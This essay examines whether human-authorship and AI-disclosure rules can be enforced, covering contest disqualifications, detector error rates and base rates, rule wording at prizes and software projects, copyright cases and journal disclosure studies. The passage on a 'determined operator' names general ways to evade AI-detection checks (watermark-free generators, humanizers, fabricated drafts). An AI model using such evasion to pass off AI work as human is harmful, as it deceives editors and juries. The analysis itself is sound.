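# Can human-authorship requirements be enforced against capable AI agents?

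## What a human-authorship requirement asks, and what enforcing it involves

A human-authorship requirement is a rule that a person, not an AI system, must make a submitted work or some stated part of it. Journals, courts, competitions and software projects increasingly impose such rules, or milder ones that allow AI use if authors declare it. Whoever enforces these rules has to establish how a work was made, often with little evidence besides the work itself.

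A microscopy contest shows how awkward enforcement can be. According to TechSpot's *Nikon photography contest winner loses title* (2026), Nikon's Small World in Motion accepts any film or time-lapse sequence taken through a microscope. Nikon interprets its rules as allowing AI to enhance such footage but not to generate it. In September 2026 the top prize went to a video that supposedly showed cilia, the tiny beating hairs of the airway, in a child with a disease that makes them beat abnormally. Robert Hirst, a scientist at Leicester University who has diagnosed the disease for 20 years, said publicly that AI had generated the video. The winner, an optical engineer, replied that he had used AI only to enhance real footage, and Nikon at first agreed that this was within the rules. In October it re-examined the video and the supporting materials, consulted its judges and disqualified the entry.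 *Nikon Disqualifies Winning Video Over AI Use After Weeks of Controversy* (Khedkar, 2026) reports that the company would not give details of its checks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what evidence led Nikon to reverse its decision when neither the video nor the rule had changed.

Literary juries disagreed that autumn about what evidence to use. In RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026), the president of the Académie Goncourt defended dropping a novel because several AI detectors agreed. The Caine Prize for African Writing kept a winner whose story a detector had flagged, and Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* that it relied on interviews and the metadata of drafts.

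### Three kinds of rule

Rules about AI and authorship differ in what an enforcer must establish, and this difference matters more for enforcement than how strict the rules sound.

Enforcing a human-authorship requirement depends on knowing the origin of the work. One photography competition's *AI-Generated Imagery Verification and Authenticity Policy* (2026) excludes images created "wholly or substantially" with generative tools, as well as alterations that add synthetic content. Photographers may still crop, correct colours and remove dust. To apply the policy, an organiser has to know what the camera recorded and what happened to the file afterwards. For an essay, the organiser would have to know who or what produced the sentences. In many essays, a person wrote or rewrote some parts and AI wrote or rewrote others.

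A disclosure rule allows AI use but requires the author to declare it. For example, the 2026 AI Creativity Awards require each entrant to list the tools or models used, the generated or transformed elements, the source material and the human direction behind the work (Graphic Competitions, *2026 AI Creativity Awards*, 2026). The enforcer has to establish whether the declaration is accurate. This is easier than enforcing a ban, because honest users of AI have less reason to hide it. But if an entrant leaves something out, the enforcer still has to uncover a hidden fact about how the work was made, as under a ban.

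An accountability rule holds a named person answerable for a work's content, however the work was made. The enforcer needs to know who signed the work, whether that person exists and can bear a penalty, and whether the content is sound. Anyone can look up a citation to see whether it is false, without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Institutions often combine these requirements. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics calls for open disclosure of automated tools and also makes human authors responsible for correctness and citation. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) cites the declaration with approval and is itself an unusually well-documented test case. Schnell, a mathematical scientist at the University of Michigan, chose the problem and the direction of the argument. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro proposed structures and titles, found candidate literature and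 generated portions of early drafts. Schnell then rewrote most sections, corrected errors and took full responsibility for the result. A strict human-authorship requirement would exclude this paper or start an argument about how much machine-drafted wording had survived. The paper would satisfy a disclosure rule because it includes this history. Under an accountability rule, the history would not matter, and a reader would need only Schnell's name and a way to check the mathematics.

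### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to obtain is the author's signed declaration. It puts the author's claim on record, so an enforcer can punish the author if the claim later proves false, but it doesn't show that the claim is true. The Nikon winner's account of enhancement was a declaration of this kind. The company changed its view of the entry even though, as far as anyone has reported, the winner's account stayed the same.

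Enforcers can also infer from the finished work whether AI produced it. Sometimes a person does this. In July 2026, online viewers of a prize-winning calligraphy piece in the Chinese city of Dongguan noticed that its punctuation marks were identical throughout, which is odd for handwriting, and the organisers then confirmed that AI had generated it (Li, 2026, *AI entries stripped of contest prizes as organizers improve screening*). More often the work goes through a detector, a program that estimates from the work alone whether AI produced it. In both cases, the evidence is that the work resembles AI output. Schnell separates four claims between that resemblance and a penalty: that the text has features typical of AI output, that AI probably produced it, that a particular person did a particular thing, and that the person broke a rule. A detector can help with the first two at most. Even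 there it has trouble with mixed authorship, because a single score does not separate text that AI generated from text that AI only helped with (*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, 2026).

Process evidence consists of drafts, timestamps, notes, correspondence or recordings that show how a work was made. It can show a piece developing through false starts and revisions over a plausible stretch of time. It cannot rule out that the author copied passages from a chatbot on another screen, and Schnell warns that people can manipulate some of these records. Missing records are weak evidence of guilt, because many honest writers keep no drafts. Enforcers often also interview the author or ask for a piece of writing under supervision. These checks show whether the person understands the work and can extend it, which is often what a teacher wants to know, but they do not show how the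 submitted text was written.

Finally, a work may carry a mark of origin, such as a watermark (a hidden signal in a generator's output) or signed metadata (a cryptographically signed statement about a file's origin and edits). An intact mark can be strong evidence of what it records, but a missing mark shows very little because many tools don't add one. Schnell notes that a valid signature does not establish that the recorded history is true or complete.

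### Error rates and the base rate

All of this evidence can mislead, but researchers routinely measure how often only for detectors. A detector gives each work a score, and the enforcer picks a threshold at or above which a work counts as AI-made. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), an audit of four detectors, defines two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of human-made works that the detector flags as AI-made, and the false negative rate is the share of AI-made works that it fails to flag.

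Neither rate answers the question an editor has on seeing a flag, which is how likely it is that this work came from AI. For that the editor also needs the base rate, the share of all submissions that are in fact AI-made. Schnell works through an imaginary case. Take a detector with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 5%, and give it 10,000 essays of which 1% are AI-made. It flags 95 of the 100 AI-made essays. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 human ones, which is 495. Of the 590 flagged essays, then, only 95 came from AI:

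95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

About five out of six accusations would be against innocent people. If half of the essays were AI-made, the same detector would flag 4,750 AI-made essays and 250 human ones, so 95% of its flags would be correct. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but the share of AI-made essays is different.

Base rates in real competitions can be far above 1%. Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award, which allows AI, counted 491 of its 2,107 entries in 2026 (about 23%) as partly AI-created, according to the online list *Award-Winning AI Literature*. An organiser who bans AI gets no such count, because entrants then have reason to hide their use of it. The organiser must therefore interpret flags without knowing the base rate, which is needed to estimate how likely a flag is to be correct.

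Moving a detector's threshold can't lower both error rates at once, because some people write in a way that scores high and some AI output scores low. With a higher threshold, the detector wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses more AI text. A lower threshold does the reverse. The size of the effect varies with the detector. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), the detector GPTZero's false positive rate on essays rose about tenfold under looser settings that also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as AI use.

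A better detector can reduce both false accusations and missed cases, up to a point. Schnell explains that if either a person or a machine could plausibly have written a text, no analysis of that text alone can establish for certain which one did. That requires more evidence, such as a longer sample, a set of drafts or a conversation with the author. Without it, someone has to decide which error is worse. Jabarian and Imas advise a high threshold for flagging text when a false accusation does more harm than a missed case, and a low one when a missed case does more harm. A prize jury that can ruin a writer's reputation should therefore use a different threshold from a website that screens product reviews.

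### When the submitter may be an agent

Much of the older practice of judging submissions assumed that they came from a person, who might have had help. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools and accounts, and it can write a work, submit it and reply to the reviewers. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it or submits its output. The operator may read all of that output before submission or none of it.

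AI undermines signs of a human author that editors and juries could once mostly take for granted. One was effort, since a finished story or a working piece of software took days to make, which suggested that somebody cared about it. The Hoshi winner Kamome Ashizawa used AI to make 101 stories in three weeks for the 2022 award, though Ashizawa wrote most of the winning story.

Fluency is no longer a reliable sign of human authorship either. *Award-Winning AI Literature* also records a 2023 Chinese science fiction story whose title, prose, illustrations and even pen name were generated by AI in 66 rounds of prompting. The judges gave it a second prize without knowing this, though the organiser knew. The prize is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 18 stories shared second prize and 90 of roughly 200 entries received some award. But the models have improved greatly since then.

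The loss of responsiveness is probably the most serious, because questioning the author is the natural remedy for doubtful evidence. Schnell argues for its value using Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with unseen respondents and tries to tell the machine from the human. An interrogator can follow up a strange answer or return to an inconsistency, whereas a detector has only a fixed text. Questioning works well for a teacher with the student in the room, but a journal editor or software maintainer usually corresponds in writing with someone they have never met, and an agent can handle that correspondence too. Before submitting *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell had two AI systems look for problems that reviewers might raise; an agent could go on to draft the replies. A prompt and intelligent answer by email is therefore weak evidence of who wrote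 the work, though the same answer given in person, under supervision, is still some evidence about the person giving it.

Penalties also become harder to apply. A ban hurts a scholar with one name and one career much more than it hurts an operator whose agent can keep submitting from a new account, unless the enforcer can link the accounts to one person.

### What would count as success

People who argue about whether these rules work often have different aims in mind. The most modest aim is to deter most people from submitting AI-made work. Many authors will follow a clear rule because it is the rule, or because a prize or publication isn't worth even a small risk of exposure. An enforcer with only this aim can accept weak evidence in individual cases, and should judge the rule by whether the share of AI-made submissions falls after it is introduced and by how many honest authors it puts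 off.

A harder standard is catching careless people, who paste in raw output and leave traces such as the identical punctuation marks in Dongguan. A detector or an attentive reader can help here, provided that false positives are rare and someone carefully reviews each flagged case before acting on it.

The hardest standard to meet is stopping a determined operator who knows the checks and prepares for them. This operator can choose a generator that leaves no watermark, run the text through a "humanizer" (software that disguises AI writing from detectors), have the agent produce drafts on request, and try elsewhere after a rejection. Stopping them takes evidence that they cannot fake, or at least cannot fake easily. Good results against careless users do not show that a check meets this standard. Jabarian and Imas, whose audit found some detectors very accurate, expect an arms race and do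 not expect their results to hold over time.

It is also hard to tell whether enforcement works against determined operators. In the study of admissions essays, the researchers could not meaningfully estimate the false negative rate because they did not know which applicants had used AI. Contest organisers and editors who disqualify nobody all year likewise cannot tell whether they received no AI-made entries or missed them all.

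## Writing a rule that can be checked

An organiser who wants to keep AI work out needs a rule that states which uses of AI count, how much is too much, who vouches for the work, what proof the organiser may ask for and when, and what happens to someone who breaks the rule. If the rule is vague on any of these points, people tend not to notice until somebody makes an accusation.

### What counts as AI use, and how much

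Some organisers rely on a short list of verbs. The Bath Novel Award's *Prize terms and submissions information* bars entries for its children's prize that were "originated, written or edited by artificial intelligence". Taken literally, "edited" covers a writer who accepts a comma from a grammar checker that runs on a language model. The Writers' Union of Canada avoids this problem in a mentorship programme by allowing standard spelling and grammar checks while forbidding AI tools that generate, rewrite or edit. But many grammar checkers now also offer to rephrase whole sentences, so the same tool can perform both the allowed function and the forbidden one. Realm Makers' *Generative AI Policy for The Realm Awards and The Aurora Contest* (2026) instead defines generative AI by function, as any system that produces new content in response to prompts or inputs, including features built into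 other software.

CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, bars from its literary prizes "texts originating, in whole or in part, from artificial intelligence platforms". David Gaertner examines this wording in *Defending the Human* (Trace & Address, 2026). "Originating" emphasizes where the words first came from, so the rule seems to exclude a paragraph that AI wrote and a person polished. It is arguable whether the rule also excludes a paragraph that a person wrote and AI polished.

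The Caine Prize has a longer rule for 2027. According to its *Enter the Prize* page, publisher and author confirm that a story "reflects the writer's own thinking, creativity, voice and judgment", that AI did not generate it, and that it complies with a separate AI Use Policy. Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing tools, reports that under this policy AI-generated text stays ineligible even after a person edits or rewrites it, but spelling and grammar tools remain acceptable. The prize accepts translated work and gives the translator 30% of the money, but it bars stories translated using AI, so an author who wrote every word could lose eligibility because of the translator's methods.

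Ideas are harder to cover because a plot borrowed from a chatbot may leave no trace in the prose. The Caine phrase "own thinking" plausibly applies to such a plot, and Bath's "originated" might too.

CBC and Realm Makers set the limit on AI-produced material at zero by excluding work that AI produced even "in part". That avoids arguments about percentages, but an honest novelist who accepts one AI rephrasing can then be in breach. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found that software projects often use a softer limit, requiring contributors to disclose AI use only if it was "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful". Two programmers who used AI in the same way could honestly disagree about whether they had to disclose it.

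The policy of Drupal, a system for building websites, also uses the word "significant" but fixes this problem by giving examples. Contributors must disclose using AI to generate whole functions, classes or long blocks of documentation, however carefully they reviewed the output, but they don't have to disclose single-line autocomplete or basic syntax corrections. Contributors can apply this test without guessing, but it doesn't help maintainers see what a contributor did.

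### Who vouches for the work

Only publishers can enter stories for the Caine Prize. The publisher signs an AI declaration when entering a story, and the writer signs one only if shortlisted. Other prizes also rely on publishers. Elana Rabinovitch, who runs Canada's Giller Prize, said publishing houses are better placed to judge whether their authors used AI because they work closely with them (Thompson, 2026, *Canada's literary awards say publishers are in best position to sniff out AI*).

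That is true of an editor who saw a book through several drafts. A magazine that received a finished story by email knows little more than the jury. The Caine timetable makes this worse, because eligible stories appeared between October 2023 and October 2026, before the prize announced its new policy. Publishers may have to vouch for work they edited three years ago, when they had no particular reason to ask how the author wrote it or to keep records.

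Starting with the 2027 awards, the *Integrity policy* for D&AD's advertising and design awards requires a senior representative of each entrant to sign a card. The signer confirms that the entrant has fully disclosed any AI use, and personally accepts accountability for the entry on the organisation's behalf. This person may know no more about the work than a publisher would, but has a reason to find out because their job and reputation are at risk.

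Most open-source policies assume that a person is using the AI tool, and only a handful cover agents that submit code by themselves, according to *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, a survey by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk. Matplotlib, a plotting library, bans bots and agents from posting AI-generated content. The Python package manager uv refuses autonomous agents and requires a human who understands the work. Terraform, an infrastructure tool, instead asks agents to identify themselves in the title of a submission and offers faster processing in return, as Hora and Robbes report. That gives an honest operator some reason to comply. But if an agent ticks a box confirming that "I" reviewed the code, it is unclear whose statement that is. A drafter can close this gap by making the operator answerable for every declaration made through the agent's account.

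### Proof and penalties

Under the CBC rules, a writer who can't provide "adequate proof" of eligibility faces disqualification. Gaertner points out in Trace & Address that the rules do not specify what counts as proof of human authorship, who can ask for it or what would prompt the request. A writer therefore can't know what evidence to keep, and the organiser has to invent a standard during a dispute, as CBC may now have to do.

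A course policy at Villanova University is much more specific. Students may use AI for a first draft, an outline or code, but they must name the tool, the date and the prompts, even if they have edited the output heavily. They must also keep the original output and produce it on request. If questions arise, students must authenticate their authorship, and the policy lists drafts, notes, version histories and complete transcripts of AI assistance as useful evidence. This is a lot of record-keeping for an essay, but students know about it in advance. The Inquirer's *The burden of human authorship in the age of ChatGPT* describes a lighter requirement at the F. Sionil Jose Young Writers Award in the Philippines, which assumes good faith and requires proof only when questions arise.

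Some organisers also limit their own checks. The Commonwealth Foundation does not run AI checkers on entries to its short story prize because it believes that giving unpublished work to a program raises problems of consent and ownership. Entangled Text reports that the Caine policy requires a writer's consent before a detector scan. This binds only the prize, and because Caine stories are already in print, any reader can paste one into a detector and post the score. A consent clause also needs to specify what happens when a writer refuses. If refusing counts against the writer, the consent is hardly voluntary, but if it has no effect, anyone with something to hide will refuse.

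After the dispute over its 2026 winner, the Caine Prize also promised on its *Press* page to give judges guidance on raising concerns and to publish a process for reviewing them. Such a process can be useful even when the evidence is poor, because an accused writer then knows who will decide and on what basis.

Penalties vary more in software than in literature, where the usual one is disqualification. Drupal prefers to educate first. It may temporarily ban a contributor while they learn the rules, and it reserves permanent bans for clear disregard of the rules or disrespect towards others. The OWASP security project's cheat sheets have a narrower clause that lets maintainers close or delete a contribution if its author didn't declare AI use. Deno, a program for running JavaScript, requires disclosure but doesn't penalize AI use itself. Of these arrangements, Deno's gives people the least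 reason to lie. They have the most reason to lie under a rule that allows no AI use and has disqualification as its only penalty, because someone who admits that AI reworked one paragraph is disqualified just like someone who admits to generating the whole book.

### What software projects have chosen

Hora and Robbes searched the contribution guidelines and dedicated AI policy files of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories with at least 100 commits and some activity in 2026. They found 118 projects with rules on AI. Since they looked mainly in files with standard names, they may have missed rules kept elsewhere.

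| Content of the policy | Projects (of 118) |
|---|---|
| Welcomes AI use | 60 |
| Permits it without encouraging it | 32 |
| Discourages it | 26 |
| Requires disclosure | 60 |
| Requires a human in the loop | 88 |

The first three rows add up to all 118 projects, while the last two overlap with them. "Discourages" ranges from Mastodon, which does not "generally encourage" AI assistance, to PostgREST, which expressly forbids it. The disclosure count is slightly too high because it includes Electron, whose policy only encourages disclosure. Four projects tell contributors they need not disclose AI use. That leaves 54 that neither require disclosure nor waive it, and at most 26 of those discourage AI. So at least 28 projects accept AI code without specifying whether contributors must disclose it.

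The most common requirement is a human in the loop, which generally means that a person has reviewed the code, understands it and can explain it. In the previous section's terms, this is mostly an accountability rule.

RedMonk surveyed about 86 major foundations and projects and found 72 formal policies, a far higher share than in the GitHub sample. Most allow AI contributions, but the conditions vary widely. Outright bans first clustered around low-level systems software and have since spread to game engines and desktop programs such as the image editor GIMP. The survey also found that projects had adopted incompatible disclosure labels. The Apache Software Foundation recommends a "Generated-by:" tag in the note that accompanies a change, while the OpenInfra Foundation uses both that tag and "Assisted-By:", according to a February 2026 RedMonk article.

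Several organisations rely on the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement in which contributors confirm they have the right to submit their code. The Linux Foundation and the QEMU emulator project both ask whether someone using AI can truthfully sign it. The foundation accepts AI-generated code if the licensing permits it, but QEMU bans it.

### Where copyright law draws the line

US copyright law has long required a human author. The leading case on AI is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register an image and named an AI system as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused. A federal court upheld the refusal in 2023, an appeals court affirmed in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Works without a human author therefore still can't be copyrighted. Nobody had to investigate how the image was made, because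 Thaler had stated the machine's role on the application. The appeals court did not decide how much a person must contribute when using AI.

The Copyright Office decides case by case whether a person's contribution to AI-generated material amounts to authorship. In a January 2025 report, it concluded that prompts alone do not currently give a person enough control over the output to be its author. People can still claim copyright in their own expression where it remains perceptible in the output, and in their creative selection, arrangement or modification of AI material. Using AI only as an aid does not affect copyright protection.

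Copyright can divide a work and protect only the human part, but a prize jury has to accept or reject the whole entry, so copyright's distinction between human and AI-generated material is unlikely to be much use to it.

The Office, however, faces the same shortage of evidence as everyone else. Its 2023 guidance requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from their claim, but it largely relies on them to do so honestly. In 2022 it registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, and only afterwards learned from the artist's social media posts that the image generator Midjourney had produced the pictures. It replaced the registration with a narrower one covering the text and the arrangement of words and images. The Office may never question an applicant who says nothing in public, although a registration obtained with knowingly false information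 can fail when its owner tries to enforce it in court.

### One story under three wordings

Suppose a writer drafts a story, asks a chatbot to improve its structure, and then rewrites the whole thing by hand, keeping the new order of scenes. The chatbot might have returned a full text with new passages linking the scenes, or only a list of scenes in a better order.

| Rule | Chatbot returned a full text | Chatbot returned only a list |
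|---|---|---|
| Bath Novel Award: not "originated, written or edited" by AI | Ineligible | Probably ineligible, if planning the order counts as editing |
| CBC: not originating "in whole or in part" from AI | Unclear: the linking passages began as AI text, but the writer replaced the wording | Probably eligible, since every sentence began with the writer |
| Caine Prize: AI text stays ineligible after rewriting | Ineligible if the rewritten linking passages remain | Doubtful: there was no AI prose, but the "judgment" about structure was partly a machine's |

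The finished story could be identical in both columns. Only the full chat log could show which history was true, if the writer had kept it and handed it over. In a copyright application, the writer could claim the sentences but arguably not the order of the scenes.

### What an enforcer can observe

During Drupal's policy discussion, contributor Alex Skrypnyk objected that nobody can enforce a rule that nobody can verify, and that maintainers should judge code by its quality alone. Another contributor, who posts as catch, replied that someone has to read code to judge its quality, and that AI lets people submit thousands of lines they have never read. A rule amounting to "don't post bad code", catch added, would also discourage beginners who were trying hard. Quality is easier to check than origin, but checking it takes up the reviewers' time that many of these policies are meant to protect.

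Rules that depend on observable facts mostly concern what people do at or after submission. An enforcer can check whether a named person signed the declaration, the disclosure line is present, the tests pass and the author supplied drafts when asked. Other rules depend on past facts that are hidden from the enforcer, such as where the sentences originated, whether AI edited them, whether the thinking was the writer's own and whether AI's share was "significant". These rules still guide honest people, and they give an organiser grounds to act when someone confesses or, like the comic book artist, mentions online that they used AI. RedMonk calls enforcement of bans on AI code "largely symbolic".

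Rule writers can sometimes replace a requirement that enforcers can't check with one they can. Under Villanova's policy, a teacher who asks for the original AI output only has to show that the student did not provide it. Such a rule penalizes honest people who lost their files, and an agent can still fabricate drafts. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires contributors to "fully understand all code". Maintainers can't observe that understanding directly, but contributors must also be able to explain their changes without AI tools. Like any questioning of an author, this test means little unless it is done live.

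Even the identity of the submitter can be hard to check. Storybook, a tool for building user interfaces, requires "a real person" to open every issue (bug report) and pull request (proposed change). But RedMonk found that when a GitHub user had GitHub's Copilot assistant generate a bug report, the report appeared under that user's name with no sign that AI had written it.

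## Asking authors to declare AI use: the evidence from journals

Thousands of scholarly journals now require authors to declare their use of AI, so publishing is a large test of whether people obey a disclosure rule.

Two advisory bodies did much to set the norm. One is the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), and the other is the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says that a chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. It also says that people who used a chatbot should describe how in the cover letter and, where it applies, in the paper. COPE's *Authorship and AI tools* adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity and so can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. The main publishers have similar policies. *Science*, PNAS, Elsevier, Springer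 Nature, Sage and Taylor & Francis all allowed AI use in 2024 if authors disclosed it, according to *Cutting-edge AI tools revolutionizing scientific research in life sciences*.

Journals agree much less about what authors may do with AI than about whether they must disclose it. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* covers 100 journals, of which 96 required disclosure and 77 allowed AI-generated content. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* reports that 79 of the 84 journals with AI guidelines required disclosure, but only 22 allowed AI-generated content and 38 prohibited it. The same honest declaration can therefore be acceptable at one journal and lead to rejection at another. Abulibdeh, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *From policing authors to stewarding science*, call disclosure "a shared norm without a shared operational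 standard".

### What authors declare in print

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) is the largest study of these rules, covering 5,114 journals from the top quarter of their fields. In January 2025, 3,556 of these required disclosure and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. Another 27, including the *Annals of Mathematics*, banned AI-generated papers, and two allowed AI use without requiring authors to declare it. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

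He and Bu then used word frequencies in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers, published between January 2021 and June 2025, to estimate how much AI text each group of papers contained. The AI share rose steeply from 2023, about equally fast at journals with and without a policy. Its logarithm rose by an average of 0.042 a month at journals with a policy and 0.059 at those without, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.72).

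Disclosure rules permit AI use, so this result doesn't show that they failed. He and Bu suggest that preventing AI use may not be the real aim of such policies. Bans do aim to prevent it, but only 27 journals had one, which is too few to judge bans by, and He and Bu grouped them with the journals that require disclosure. Their test could also miss a real effect. In one subgroup, average monthly growth was 0.077 with a policy and −0.020 without, and even that gap was not statistically significant.

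He and Bu's count of actual declarations is better evidence of compliance. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text they could search, only 76 (about 0.1%) declared that AI had helped with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. By then the estimated AI share was about 40 times the disclosure rate, which He and Bu interpret as one declaration for every 40 papers with signs of AI use.

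The 40-to-1 figure is less reliable than the size of the study suggests. The searchable sample included only 4,513 papers from 2025, so a declaration rate of 0.43% means at most 19 papers declared AI use. The sample is also heavily skewed towards open-access journals, where AI text grew faster.

Some authors whose papers contain no declaration may also have complied. He and Bu describe the 76 papers as having a declaration in the methods or acknowledgments, though their search patterns also covered ethics statements and separate AI declarations. But a few journals ask for the declaration in a cover letter or on a submission form, where a search of published papers can't find it. He and Bu also had no dates for the policies, so many of the papers they searched may have appeared before their journal had one.

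Many journals require authors to declare AI that "edits" a text but not AI that checks its grammar. In *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, Matsubara (2026) regards the criteria for this distinction as unclear. He and Bu's estimate of AI use includes some that authors had no duty to report, because it cannot separate polished text from generated text.

It is also unclear whether the policies produced the few declarations that appeared. Two-thirds of the 76 papers came from journals with an AI policy, and about 70% of all the journals had one. If the policies strongly encouraged authors to declare, those journals should account for more than 70% of the papers. This comparison is rough because journals differ greatly in size.

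Smaller studies of published papers also found few declarations, though the share was not always as low as 0.1%. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found them in 51 of 2,046 empirical articles (2.5%) from the first seven months of 2025. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) searched the acknowledgments of 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open*, a large medical journal, and found 15 (0.2%) that disclosed using a language model to help with the writing. A commercial detector flagged 195 of the articles, but only six of those disclosed such help.

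### What authors declare when a form asks

Some medical publishers ask every author at submission whether they used AI. The JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA Network Open* and 12 other journals, has done so since August 2023. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, reports that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts submitted up to May 2025. In a later count of more than 105,000 manuscripts, which ran to October 2025, the rate rose from 1.71% to 5.97%, according to MedPage Today's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026).

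BMJ Group made its question about AI use mandatory in April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, reports that authors declared AI use in 1,431 of 25,114 submissions to 49 journals by November of that year. According to MedPage Today, the share rose from 4.5% in April to 7.3% in October.

| Source | Where authors declared AI use | Papers or manuscripts | Share declaring it |
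|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Published paper | 75,172 | 0.1% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | Published acknowledgments | 7,251 | 0.2% |
| *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* | Published paper | 2,046 | 2.5% |
| Perlis and colleagues | Answer at submission | 82,829 | 2.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | Answer at submission | 25,114 | 5.7% |

These rates come from different fields and years, but data from *JAMA Network Open* allow a closer comparison. Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of manuscripts submitted to the journal, about 20 times the rate that Wolfrath and colleagues found in the acknowledgments of its published articles.

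Part of that gap comes from differences between the two datasets rather than from the form. Wolfrath and colleagues began with articles from January 2022, before ChatGPT existed and well before the journal asked about AI. They searched for the names of particular language models and ignored declarations about code or figures, whereas authors answering the question at submission also declared using AI for data analysis. Published articles also leave out manuscripts that were rejected or withdrawn before review, which were more likely to have declared AI use in the JAMA Network data. Still, even if all 15 printed disclosures had appeared in the most recent half of the articles, the rate there would be only about 0.4%.

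A direct question probably increases honesty, partly because it reaches authors who never read the guidelines. It also makes AI use harder to conceal without lying, since an author who leaves it out of the acknowledgments can claim to have forgotten, but one who falsely answers "no" has made a false statement. However, none of these studies randomly assigned authors to one form or another, and the medical education articles show that printed declarations can be nearly as common as answers on a form.

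The form's design also matters. In the BMJ data, 31.4% of those who declared AI use did not name the tool, an omission that a required field could prevent. If readers are supposed to see the declaration, a journal could print the answer automatically instead of relying on authors to write it again.

Even a mandatory question misses most AI use. AlFayyad and colleagues compare their 5.7% with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers reported using AI in their research. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because researchers who sometimes use AI may not have used it on a given manuscript. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) has better evidence because it compared detected and declared use in its own submissions. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector on manuscripts submitted to its ten journals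 and found AI text in 23% of abstracts from 2024. The same detector had flagged only 0.22% of abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes *Nature*'s report that fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their AI use, although the AACR requires it. In the first half of 2025, the detector flagged 36% of abstracts, but only 9% of submissions declared AI use. This gap of about four to one is a tenth of He and Bu's, but it still means that most authors who used AI did not declare it.

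### Why authors stay silent

Avi Staiman, who owns a company that edits and translates academic papers, has trained researchers across Europe in using AI and often asks them whether they report it. In The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, he says that those who don't are mainly afraid to, because a paper has to get past several editors and reviewers, and one who dislikes AI may be enough to get it rejected. His company has seen a surge in requests to remove the signs of AI from texts, even though most publishers allow AI help with writing. These are one businessman's impressions rather than survey results, but the requests suggest that some authors would rather pay to hide permitted AI use than declare it.

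Researchers have tested whether people think less of those who use AI. He and Bu cite Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma: How AI disclosure erodes trust* (2025) and Reif, Larrick and Soll's *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025). Neither is a study of peer review, where declaring AI use might have a larger or smaller effect.

The journals' own records at most suggest that editors penalize AI use itself. Manuscripts that declared AI use were rejected more often at the JAMA Network, and Evanko and Di Natale found that manuscripts with detected AI text were rejected before review substantially more often, wherever the authors worked. But careless authors may both rely on AI and write worse papers, in which case editors were reacting to the papers' quality. To separate these explanations, a journal would have to send reviewers the same manuscript with and without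 a declaration.

If declaring AI use carries a penalty, it will fall unevenly. At the JAMA Network, corresponding authors from countries where English is not an official language were more likely to declare AI use, and about two-thirds of all declarations concerned correcting or refining language. An honest author writing in a second language would then be penalized for help that many editors consider harmless.

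Other authors don't know what to declare. Staiman asks whether researchers must report using an AI search tool to find literature, or getting their whole research question from a chatbot. One early-career researcher told Staiman that he doesn't declare AI use when it only speeds up a task he could have done himself. That is a sensible personal rule, but it's not what journals ask for. Some people may not notice they are using AI, because companies have built it into search engines and word processors. When a reader questioned the JAMA Network findings, the researchers answered in *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions—Reply* that authors may disagree about what they should disclose.

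Finally, authors know that few journals check. Declaring AI use might count against them immediately, while concealing it is penalized only if an editor discovers it and decides to act. Requiring an answer makes being caught more serious but no more likely. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* warns editors that authors might not disclose AI use even when asked. Roy Perlis, who led the JAMA Network study, told MedPage Today that "we simply have to trust authors to be honest".

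An AI agent that submits papers will fill in the form as its operator instructs, unaffected by embarrassment about disclosing AI use. Its declaration therefore shows only what the operator wanted the journal to believe.

### Penalties, and a test that caught reviewers

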